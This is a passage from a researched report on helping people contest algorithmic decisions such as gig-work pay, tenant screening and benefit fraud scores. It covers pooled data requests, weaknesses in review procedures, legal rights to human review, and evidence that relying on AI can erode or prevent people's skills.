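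Pressure to agree could lead a group of refused applicants to conclude that every refusal is unjust. Schmude and colleagues recommend combining individual and group work. Learners could judge each refusal letter alone and write down their answer before the group discusses it, and the trainer could ask one person to argue that the refusal was right.

### Pooling data requests

Some errors can't be seen in one person's file, so affected people have to combine their evidence to detect them. The best-documented example concerns Uber drivers in the United Kingdom. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, helps drivers request their own data under data protection law. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed files volunteered by 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

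Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London, in which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately. Drivers could not see what the passenger had paid, and Uber forbade them to ask. When the press reported that Uber's share could reach 47%, a spokesman said the figure was lower when averaged over a week and had "remained stable for many years".

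The pooled files showed otherwise. In the year after the change, Uber's median share rose, and Uber took as much as 50% on some trips. Average hourly pay fell after inflation, drivers spent more time waiting without pay, and they could no longer use past trips to predict what a similar trip would earn. A minority of drivers earned more, so a driver who looked only at her own pay could have misjudged everyone else's. The drivers were volunteers, and the study compares pay before and after the change, so other changes in the market may explain part of the fall.

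This took far more than a template letter. Each driver's request typically produced 40 to 45 disorganised files. The researchers spent two years on the project, wrote software to clean the data, and removed names before analysing it. They showed early charts to 15 drivers. After some confusion, most understood and valued a graph of hourly pay with and without waiting time. The drivers had to learn that they could request their data, what they would be sharing, and how to read the result, but they did not need to learn data analysis.

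Pooled requests have also led to court orders. Worker Info Exchange brought the cases against Uber and its rival Ola that ended in the Amsterdam appeal rulings of 2023. According to the trade site TaxiPoint, one case concerned four drivers Uber had dismissed, and another concerned six whose data Uber had refused to give them. Uber did not comply with the April ruling, so in October the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

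Companies may object to coordinated requests. Uber argued that the drivers' collective action abused data protection rights, but a court in Amsterdam rejected this and confirmed that outside organisations could act for them (TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*). The European Commission's proposal on abusive access requests could reopen the question. The union also complained about an earlier ruling that drivers had to show they had been subject to an automated decision before they could demand an explanation (Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*). Even after the appeal, workers often knew too little about a platform's data to know what to ask for (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (2023)). A union can solve that problem for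 everyone by studying the first few replies and improving the letter.

Journalists have used similar methods to investigate welfare systems. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, helped people in Europe request their own data and separately asked authorities for source code and technical documents. It found that fraud-detection algorithms processed information about claimants' mental health, clothes and sexual relations, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism. One claimant's appeal would probably have concerned only her own score.

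### Who should carry the burden

Training affected people means asking them to do unpaid work to correct systems they did not choose. The people in the holiday-rental interviews agreed that correcting an AI's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One thought that the city's employees should contest the AI's result before sending any letter.

Many claimants already do much of this work. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Turning noise into signal* describes a man whom the authorities advised to apply for benefits as a single parent and add his wife's details later. The advice caused great anxiety, because leaving her out might have counted as fraud. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, recounts how agencies that use fraud-detection algorithms have wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom lost their jobs or went bankrupt.

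A course could make this unfairness worse. An agency might use it to justify checking its own decisions less carefully, or treat everyone who doesn't appeal as having accepted the result. The people with the most time and education may also benefit most, as they seemed to in some of the property-tax trials. Institutions can also correct many more errors than individuals can, as Michigan's unemployment agency did when it reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

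The usual reply is that institutions seldom start such checks without pressure. Claimants had sued Michigan two years before the agency finished its review, and Uber faced penalties only because drivers had objected. Near Boston, a lawyer preparing a case against a tenant-screening algorithm needed people it had turned down. Housing charities helped find them, and lawyers on the case helped them deal with their refusals. Until then, the lawyers could not investigate why the algorithm refused people or how the company handled appeals.

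This reply is right that safeguards need people to object, but not everyone has to. The two Dutch cases against Uber described above depended on ten drivers. The objectors also don't have to be the people affected. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, Amsterdam suspended Smart Check, a pilot system that disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents for welfare investigations, after criticism from advocacy groups, legal scholars and researchers. The need for objectors therefore justifies finding and supporting people who are willing to object, but not expecting every claimant to check the system used to assess her.

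A programme can limit the burden by having advisers write the letters and track deadlines, and by asking the affected person only for what she alone knows. It should also report repeated errors to the deciding body and the regulator, so that the next person doesn't have to find the same mistake.

### A rule for choosing

The rule below follows from the evidence above, but nobody has tested it. It depends first on how often the same person will face the decision, because skills fade without use. A reasonable check is whether a typical trainee will need the skill within about a month of the course.

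| Decision | Whom to train | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs often for the same person | Individuals, preferably with colleagues or others in the same position | Pay set by an app, or a jobseeker's many applications |
| Rare, with low stakes | Nobody, but publish a one-page guide and a model letter | A refused phone contract |
| Rare, with high stakes | Advisers, while telling everyone else whom to call and how soon | An accusation of fraud, a lost home or refused medical care |
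| Likely to contain an error that affects many people | A group with expert help, in addition to the choice above | A pay formula or a fraud score |

In serious cases, the harm from a mistake can far outweigh the expense of an adviser's time. If no adviser is available, a short course for individuals is better than nothing even for rare decisions, but it should take place as soon as possible after the refusal.

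The right choice of whom to train can change as facts emerge. The invented tenant whose file contains another woman's eviction needs a trained adviser to whom she can bring her old tenancy agreements, because the decision is rare and serious. If the adviser finds three more tenants in the shared log with a stranger's record from the same data supplier, the supplier is probably matching names badly. A joint complaint to the data protection authority could then lead the supplier to correct the files of people who never asked for help.

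## What the review must offer for a challenge to succeed

A person can prove that a refusal was mistaken and challenge it on time but still lose, because the organisation that refused her usually also decides the challenge. A trainer should therefore examine the review process before teaching anyone to use it. Some weaknesses in the process mean the trainer should teach something else, such as how to complain to a regulator, and others make training a poor use of money.

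### Five ways a procedure can fail

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sorts the obstacles into five types. The table applies them to the invented tenant whose file contains another woman's eviction and lists what an adviser can try in each case.

| Failure | What happens to the tenant | What an adviser can try |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | The agency writes only that it has refused her. | Send the model data request. |
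| Reasons without evidence | The agency blames her "rental history" but won't show her the entry. | Order her file from the data supplier, or complain to the data protection authority. |
| Evidence without a forum | She sees the false eviction, but nobody at the agency handles complaints. | Go to a regulator, an ombudsman or a court. |
| A forum without standards | An employee looks at her case again, but no rule settles what a false entry means for the result. | Ask for the criteria in writing and quote the agency's own policy. |
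| A win without a remedy | The agency agrees that the eviction isn't hers, but the entry stays on file and the flat has gone. | Ask in the appeal itself for a corrected record, a new decision and the next similar flat. |

Training helps most with the first failure and somewhat with the second. With the other three, a well-trained person writes a good appeal that nobody reads or that changes nothing. People rarely discover these failures in advance, because someone who never sees her file has no reason to find out how the agency treats appeals.

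Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users about content that platforms had removed. Some platforms offered no review. Many of the 230 users who appealed had problems, such as finding no instructions or getting no reply.

### What 168 disputes show about evidence

Stewart, an independent researcher, argues that laws on explanations mostly address the first failure and leave people facing the second. An applicant who learns that her risk score was 0.73 knows why the lender refused her but cannot check the score. To find out how much this matters, Stewart collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in fields such as hiring, housing, benefits and credit. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding against the organisation or a settlement of at least $50,000.

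| Challengers' access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, challengers with some access to evidence won 101 of 109, while those without won 1 of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference. Challengers with access to evidence won 94% of the time whether they received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

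The totals are inexact. A recount of Stewart's case list gives 94 successes in 101 cases with access and 1 in 14 without, and 53 unresolved cases instead of 48. Stewart classes three lost cases as having access in the discussion but as lacking it in the list. The list also includes Amazon's decision to drop a hiring tool after an internal audit, which no applicant had prompted, and it counts one New York audit twice. None of these corrections comes close to eliminating the gap between the two success rates.

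The more serious problem is that the gap may have little to do with evidence. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, claimants drop cases once the evidence shows nothing wrong, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a case already looks strong. Suppose 100 people have strong cases and win 90% of the time, and 100 have weak cases and win 10% of the time, whatever evidence they get. If judges grant access to the evidence in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, 82 of the 100 people with access win, against 18 of the 100 without. Access does not change anyone's chance of winning in this example, yet people with access win more than four times as often.

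Stewart's coding rules add to the difficulty. In borderline cases, Stewart coded challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. Challengers could therefore be labeled as having access because their case was strong. Stewart coded all the cases alone, though a second round on 50 cases two weeks later gave the same access label 94% of the time.

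Stewart accepts that the figures don't show that access causes success, and argues for access on grounds of fairness, saying people should lose because their evidence is weak, not because they couldn't get any. In these figures, people who challenge algorithms without evidence rarely win, so a course should teach them to ask for evidence first, though getting it may not raise their chances to anywhere near 93%.

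The one success without access to the evidence came in California, where the state's unemployment agency had locked large numbers of claimants out of their benefits. Public anger and pressure from legislators ended the lockouts. When a procedure gives people no evidence and no hearing, publicity may achieve more than many separate appeals.

### When the law rules out the claim

All six cases against online platforms failed, although Stewart classes them as having full access to evidence. Stewart attributes this mainly to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, though the Supreme Court decided one of the cases, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on a different ground. These cases are a weak test of whether access to evidence helps claimants, because the courts dismissed them before the claimants could demand internal documents.

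A claimant can have a moving story and a plausible account of how an algorithm worked, and still lose because the law doesn't recognise the claim. Refused applicants can face a similar barrier in their contracts. Several Uber and Lyft drivers in Stewart's list lost their cases over deactivated accounts because they had agreed to take disputes to private arbitration. An adviser should therefore check the contract and the applicable law before anyone spends weeks collecting evidence.

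### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes a legal right to what-if access as a remedy for missing evidence. After a refusal, a person would have 30 days to request access. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to the version of the model used to refuse her, and see the score and ranking for each. The organisation would not have to reveal how the model works.

Stewart's invented example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring system rejects with a score of 0.42. She needed 0.60.

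| Change to her application | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| Name changed from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| "25 years" of experience reworded as "extensive" | 0.64 |
| Older technologies replaced with newer ones | 0.69 |
| Graduation year changed from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |

A result would give Maria grounds for appeal if it turned the rejection into an acceptance, moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points (or more than five if she was already close to the cut-off), or formed part of a pattern of at least three changes consistent with known discrimination. The employer would then have to justify the difference, and Maria would win if it couldn't.

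Re-running the tenant's decision with the false entry removed shows what her score should have been. Maria's altered applications are mostly untrue, and instead show which features the system reacts to. The name test is the most convincing, because a person's name should not affect whether they get an engineering job. The technology test is the least convincing, because the newer tools require different skills that Maria may not have.

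### Arguments against the right

One objection is that applicants might use the tests to learn how to fool the system. Stewart replies that 50 tests are far too few to map a complex model, and that American civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords since 1968 without this problem. For fraud detection, where cheats have most to gain, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests. A benefit claimant flagged for fraud by an algorithm would then need a licensed representative to test it.

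Some of the safeguards would also hinder honest groups. Stewart wants software to flag when many people submit the same sequence of tests, but a union looking for a pattern among its members would do the same. Organisations might cheat too, by making the test version behave better than the real one, as carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart proposes surprise inspections to catch this.

The organisation would keep its formula and training data secret, because the person would see only scores and rankings. The limit on tests would also make the formula hard to work out.

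Stewart infers from the cost of credit disputes that testing would add less than a tenth to the cost of running a system. Americans dispute about 8 million entries in their credit files a year, equal to about 4% of the number of people with active credit, and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. The estimate may be too low, because running old versions of a model on demand may cost more than answering a letter.

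**False alarms.** Stewart doesn't discuss how the number of tests affects the chance of finding a ground for appeal. Stewart estimates that a harmless-looking change would move an applicant's ranking by 20 points about 8% of the time, and by 10 points about 40% of the time. Even at 8%, if the tests were independent, a person who ran ten would have a 57% chance of finding at least one ground for appeal, and a person who ran all 50 would have a 98% chance. Nearly everyone could then appeal, whether or not the refusal was correct. The right would need a rule that people name the few changes they suspect before they start, or that reviewers look at all the results together.

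### The reviewer people want

Designers of appeal procedures often ask people what they would like. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly varied features. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system.

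| Feature | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions (instead of AI alone) | 28.7 |
| The AI screens first, then a human decides (instead of AI alone) | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can choose a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |

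Participants valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%, which suggests they didn't value it only for correcting mistakes. They learned only that a review was available, not how often it overturned a rejection, so some may have imagined a better review than others did. Either way, an employer could win goodwill with an appeal that rarely overturns a rejection.

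An earlier study of refused borrowers, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that people cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. When people prefer a human, they may hope to persuade the reviewer. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, found that people who like to be in control of their lives prefer human reviewers more strongly, and suggest that humans seem easier to influence than software.

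People also think better of a decision-maker that includes a human. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people read about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. In some versions an AI decided whether to send a warning, and in others it flagged homes and an official decided. Participants rated the official with the AI as more able, more benevolent and more honest than the AI alone. Both benevolence ratings were still negative, at −0.49 for the official with the AI and −1.68 for the AI alone, on a scale from −3 to 3.

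An earlier loan study by the same lead researcher found no benefit from human oversight, but in that study an employee checked only the cases where the algorithm was unsure. In the rental study, the official judged every flagged home. This difference suggests that people respond better to a human who makes the decision than to one who supervises a machine. Both studies were about initial decisions, not appeals.

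People may not notice when a human reviewer does very little. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw an algorithm as less fair than a human judge, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if she barely looked at it. Among Black liberal participants, the difference shrank but did not disappear. A trainee who feels heard after a review can therefore infer little from that feeling about whether anyone checked her evidence.

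### Whether reviewers really reconsider

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may repeat it, as many people did in Vicente and Matute's experiments with tissue images. Some kept making the AI's mistakes after it was turned off. An organisation that hides the AI's score from its reviewers should therefore also avoid choosing reviewers who have spent months working with the tool, though this advice is inferred from a simple picture test.

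Experts don't always defer to a score. The admissions officers Lee and colleagues studied seem to have treated it as one piece of information among many, though they had whole applications to weigh it against.

Interviews with judges show that one person can have both habits. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight American judges to think aloud while deciding whether to release invented defendants before trial. The judges used a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment, which they knew from their own courts. Most said they looked mainly at the charge and the defendant's record. But one would accept the tool's recommendation when the risk was very low or very high, and study the details only in between. Another tended to follow it for consistency, and a third had been asked to follow it during a pilot programme.

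The researchers then showed the judges counterfactual explanations, such as the recommendation the tool would have made if the defendant had missed one fewer court date. Judges first mistook these for new facts about the defendant. Once they understood the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, and no judge changed a decision because of one. The researchers gave the last four judges extra training, and nearly all of them could then explain what a counterfactual was, but they ignored the explanations too. Only one judge could imagine using a counterfactual, by asking questions about the tool if a single small change made a big difference.

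Eight judges are too few to represent reviewers in general, and they were making first decisions, not hearing appeals. Still, an appeal is safer if it doesn't depend on the reviewer thinking about the model. If a person appeals by saying "If I had no eviction, I would have scored 670", the reviewer can answer that she does have one. She gives the reviewer a fact about herself if she says instead, "I have never been evicted, and your system gives me 670 with the correct record."

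A human reviewer does not guarantee a fair hearing. In the land and housing applications near Chennai and Boston, humans made every decision, and applicants still struggled to influence them. *Contestability on the Margins*, which summarizes that research, questions the common assumption that human review is enough to hold a system to account. County assessors also replied unequally to requests for help with property tax appeals.

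A careful second look can also go against the applicant. *Second Opinions* uses data from LendingClub, an American lender that picks some borrowers at random for human checks. Borrowers whom staff checked paid higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles. The staff's changes helped predict who would default, so the staff had noticed risks that the algorithm missed. A person whose case is strong on one point and weak on another should find out whether the reviewer can make the result worse.

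### Legal rights to human review in December 2026

Most rights to a human reviewer apply only to certain kinds of decision, and the laws describe the review itself in very few words.

| Place | What the person can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Under Article 22 of the GDPR, human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision | Covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects |
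| United Kingdom | Similar safeguards under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions than the GDPR does | Doesn't apply if a human had a meaningful part in the decision |
| United States, public bodies | Due process under the Constitution, which generally includes a way to contest a decision | Covers only state action that takes away life, liberty or property, which includes many existing benefits |
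| United States, private companies | No general right. Most health plans must offer an appeal and, for many medical refusals, an independent outside review. Credit and tenant-screening agencies must investigate disputed entries. | Little or nothing for most job applicants |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Human review of an adverse decision that an AI system materially influenced | Doesn't cover earlier decisions |

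Under the European and British rules, an applicant loses this right to have a human look at a refusal again if an employee took a real part in making it, although she may have other rights under consumer, employment or administrative law. She should therefore ask what the employee did before she cites Article 22.

Lyons and colleagues report that European guidance expects the organisation to review its own decision but doesn't specify how. The usual understanding, which Yurrita, Verma and colleagues adopt, is that the reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the result. A trainee can therefore ask what the reviewer examined and whether the reviewer could have approved the application. The AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems, but this duty concerns how the system is run and gives no one a right of appeal. Vicente and Matute also point out that current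 laws don't define adequate supervision.

A legal right to a review also doesn't guarantee a genuine one. Stewart's list includes a 2025 case in which the American consumer finance regulator accused the credit bureau Experian of conducting sham investigations of disputed entries. Sometimes people can find out how an organisation reached its refusals only by suing. According to *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026), patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 over an algorithm called nH Predict, and in March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm's development and use. The patients allege that more than 90% of refusals were reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth disputes this and denies using the algorithm to decide coverage.

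### Checking a procedure before teaching it

An adviser can ask an organisation the questions below once and reuse the answers for every later client. The list draws on the evidence above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Question | Warning sign | What to teach if the sign is there |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person see the data and score behind the decision? | Only a general reason | Data requests first, with a short appeal to meet the deadline |
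| Who reviews, and can she change the result? | The same employee, or someone who can only confirm that staff followed the process | The outside route: regulator, ombudsman, tribunal or court |
| Does the reviewer read the person's evidence before the AI's output? | The score stands at the top of the reviewer's screen | A one-page appeal that opens with the decisive fact and its proof |
| Which findings lead to a reversal? | No written criteria | Arguments from the organisation's own stated policy |
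| Does the reply deal with the evidence? | A copy of the first letter | Asking in writing which documents the reviewer read |
| What changes after a win? | An apology, with the old record still in place | Asking for each remedy by name, including notice to anyone who received the wrong data |
| Can the review make things worse? | No clear answer | Checking the whole file before filing |
| How many challenges succeed? | The organisation doesn't count them | Keeping a log of clients' results |

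Organisations may describe their reviews more favourably than they deserve, so the log matters most. An adviser can start it with a few real cases that have conclusive proof of error, such as a debt that belongs to someone with a different date of birth. If the organisation rejects ten of these in a row, its review almost certainly doesn't work, because a review that corrected even one such error in four would reject all ten only about 6% of the time. An agency that finds this should stop teaching clients to write better appeals to that organisation and instead give the ten rejected files to the regulator as evidence.

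## Keeping skills when AI does part of the work

A reviewer can correct an AI system's mistake only if she can judge the case without it, and that ability may weaken if she works with the system every day. Similarly, affected people who have a chatbot write their challenge get a good letter but may learn little that would help them contest the next refusal.

Suppose a benefits office starts using software that scores claims for fraud. An experienced official who used to notice wrongly averaged wages may lose the skill because she rarely opens a payslip anymore. A new recruit may never learn it because he has had the score on his screen since his first day. Another colleague may pick up the software's errors and treat irregular wages as a sign of fraud even when the software is down. Practice with payslips could help the first two, but not the third, who would keep repeating the error until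 somebody pointed it out.

Nobody seems to have measured these effects in people who review contested decisions. The evidence comes from doctors, programmers and online volunteers.

### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the bowel, and doctors who do it well find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, reports that the study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 doctors did without AI. They found adenomas in 28.4% of the examinations done before their clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths, and in 22.4% of those done afterwards.

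The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a warning that needs follow-up and found no other direct evidence that AI erodes doctors' diagnostic skills.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

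| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Six doctors found polyps less often than at the start, five more often and two about equally often.

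The trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28% to about 23% is within the margin of error, by this report's calculation. Three of the less experienced doctors carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The Polish doctors were also using AI for some patients during the period when researchers measured their unaided results, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after people stop using the AI. An official who scores new claims with software in the morning and reviews appeals without it in the afternoon is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

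A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, so patients benefit as long as doctors keep using the AI. A reviewer of AI decisions can't accept that loss, because her job is to find the cases the system got wrong. An agency could have a second AI system check the first, but the Catalan study of reoffending models found that similarly accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

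### Absorbing the system's errors

People can also carry an AI's errors into decisions they make alone. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using the same tissue pictures as in their later experiments on warnings. As in those experiments, the AI always got one type of picture wrong.

In one experiment, 199 people judged 60 pictures, and about half of the people had advice from an AI. Everyone then judged 25 more pictures without advice. On the type of picture that the AI had gotten wrong, people who had used the AI made errors 18% of the time, compared with 5% for people who had never seen its advice.

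Another experiment tested whether working alone first protects people. The 197 participants judged 40 pictures with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without it. The table shows how often they misjudged the type of picture that the AI got wrong.

| Order | First 40 pictures | Next 40 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

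People who started with the AI hardly improved when it was switched off. Those who started alone showed they could do the task, but then followed the AI's wrong advice as often as everyone else. About 81% of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

The AI also influenced how people classified pictures it had never advised on. Five of these pictures had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so no answer was right. People who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.7 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for people who had not used it yet. In two of the later experiments by Vicente and Matute, a warning about AI errors did not detectably change this tendency. If reviewers behave similarly, a system's errors will affect them most in borderline files, where the evidence does not reveal the mistake.

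There is also evidence that an AI's bias does not carry over to decisions people later make alone. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin had 459 people act as travel agents bidding for short lets in New York. An AI predicted the lowest price each host would accept, and one version was strongly biased against Black hosts. People who used that version offered Black hosts less than white hosts, but there was no significant racial gap in the ten bids they then made alone.

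These participants had made only ten bids with the AI, compared with 40 or 60 judgements in the tissue experiments, and did not learn the results of their bids until the end. The researchers suggest both as reasons nothing carried over. People may also find it easier to drop a racial bias they disapprove of than a mistaken idea about cells. An error that looks like professional knowledge, such as "irregular wages suggest fraud", seems more likely to persist.

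People seem to pick up less bias from one another than from AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants who learned from other people's judgements of faces did not amplify the small bias in those judgements. This is a modest reason to train new reviewers on files that people decided before the AI system was introduced, although those files will contain human errors.

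### Never acquiring the skill

Several experiments have tested how much people learn when AI helps them with something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two programming tasks that required a code library they had never used. A random half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

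The developers who had used AI scored 50% on the quiz on average, and the others 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could explain that difference. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz most like checking a drafted appeal. Anthropic, the AI company that published the trial, notes that the sample was small and that the quiz came right after the task, so the result may not predict long-term skill.

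*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some of them had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

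That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, so weak participants could stay in if the AI gave them the answers. The second experiment tested people before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. Even so, a session of about 15 minutes made people measurably worse at the problems that followed.

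This matters for appeals that lead to a hearing. A claimant whose chatbot wrote a persuasive letter may have to answer an official's questions by telephone without its help. She is then in much the same position as the participants who lost their assistant, and has more reason to give up.

People can also mistake their performance with AI for their own ability, and so can their trainers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 people put six objects in order according to a set of rules. In the middle phase, some could have the AI reveal one object's position for a small charge. The researchers' predictions from that phase overestimated how well people who had used AI would do alone afterwards and underestimated how well those who had not would do.

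*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on everyday AI use show how people use the skills they have much more readily than whether they are gaining new ones. An agency's count of letters sent has the same limitation. A trainer who judges trainee advisers by the letters they produce with a chatbot would probably misjudge whether they are gaining skills.

### Does it matter how people use the AI?

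The main reply to these findings is that some uses of AI preserve learning. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers working. Twelve relied on the AI to write or repair their code, and on average they scored below 40% on the quiz. Another twelve used it to understand what they were doing, and scored 65% or more. Seven of these asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They scored 65%, about the same as people without AI, and took 22 minutes, compared with about 25 for people without AI.

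The second fractions experiment supports the same conclusion. The table shows how people did after the AI was removed, grouped by how they said they had used it.

| Use of AI | People | Problems solved | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None available | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Available but not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |

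The last row is a reason not to conclude that asking for hints protects people and asking for answers harms them. Those 37 people worked unaided, like the 277 who had no assistant, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the problems. They can't have learned fractions from an assistant they ignored, so they were probably better or more motivated from the start. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less interested. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups beforehand, but their early test had only three easy problems.

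In the puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues found that people who worked longer before asking for help improved more. The number of requests made no difference after accounting for this effort and initial ability. People chose how long to try, so this finding is also a correlation. The researchers randomly varied the price of help. People offered a lower price asked more often, and they seemed to improve less than people with no AI, but the evidence for both differences was weak.

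An experiment with high-school students by Bastani and colleagues (2025), summarised by Liu and colleagues, provides better evidence. Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it. A tutor version that guided them step by step reduced the harm but did not remove it. Because the researchers decided what kind of help students got, the students' own choices can't explain the result.

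Guided help from AI therefore probably preserves more learning than finished answers do, but no trial described here found that people learn more with guided help than without AI.

### One appeal in ten years

These experiments treat the ability to work without AI as the goal. That makes sense for programmers and students, but less so for a tenant who will appeal once in ten years. She needs to win this appeal, and she will almost certainly have a chatbot, probably a better one, to help with the next.

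A rough formula gives an idea of what the skill is worth. Let n be the number of later cases a person will handle, r the share of the skill she still has by then, Δ the extra chance of winning that the full skill adds to what a tool can do, and g the value of a win. Retained skill is then worth about

n × r × Δ × g.

Suppose Δ is 10 percentage points and g is €1,000. A tenant who will appeal once more, and will have forgotten nine tenths of what she learned by then, gains 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × €1,000 = €10. An adviser who handles 60 cases a year and keeps the skill by using it gains €6,000 a year for her clients. An evening of unaided practice is therefore not worth the tenant's time, but it is well worth the time of the adviser, or of a jobseeker or app driver who often faces such decisions.

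In his courses, Komissarov similarly distinguishes tasks that AI speeds up for people who can already do them from tasks that AI makes possible for people who couldn't do them before. AI usually speeds up writing an appeal for an adviser and makes it possible for her client. For the client, a tool like the chatbot that increased filing in the Dallas tax trial is simply a gain.

Even a person who appeals only once has to understand her own case, because she must be able to tell whether the AI's draft is true and may have to explain her grounds to an official. She can do both without being able to write an appeal alone.

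Advisers need to be good at working with and without AI. Suppose an adviser handles 60 cases a year and one AI draft in ten contains a false date or an invented rule, so six drafts are faulty. An adviser who learned the work properly might catch five of them, while one who always let the tool write might catch two. Three more clients a year would send off a faulty appeal, and the adviser would not know why they had lost.

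### Choices for a programme

A few of the choices open to a programme have been the subject of experiments, though never with people contesting refusals.

| Choice | Mainly for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the tool for hints or explanations before a finished text | Advisers and people who appeal often | Tested in school mathematics, where guided help reduced the loss of skill. Other evidence is correlational. |
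| State the grounds before the tool drafts | Everyone | Untested. It fits the correlation between independent effort and learning in the puzzle experiment. |
| Practise without AI before using it | New advisers and reviewers | Tested on tissue pictures, where it did not stop people following wrong advice. Its effect on keeping a skill is untested. |
| Judge each file before seeing the AI's output | Reviewers | Tested on other tasks as a way to reduce over-reliance, but not as a way to keep skills. |
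| Handle some cases without AI throughout the year | Advisers and reviewers | Untested. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether there is a loss to prevent. |
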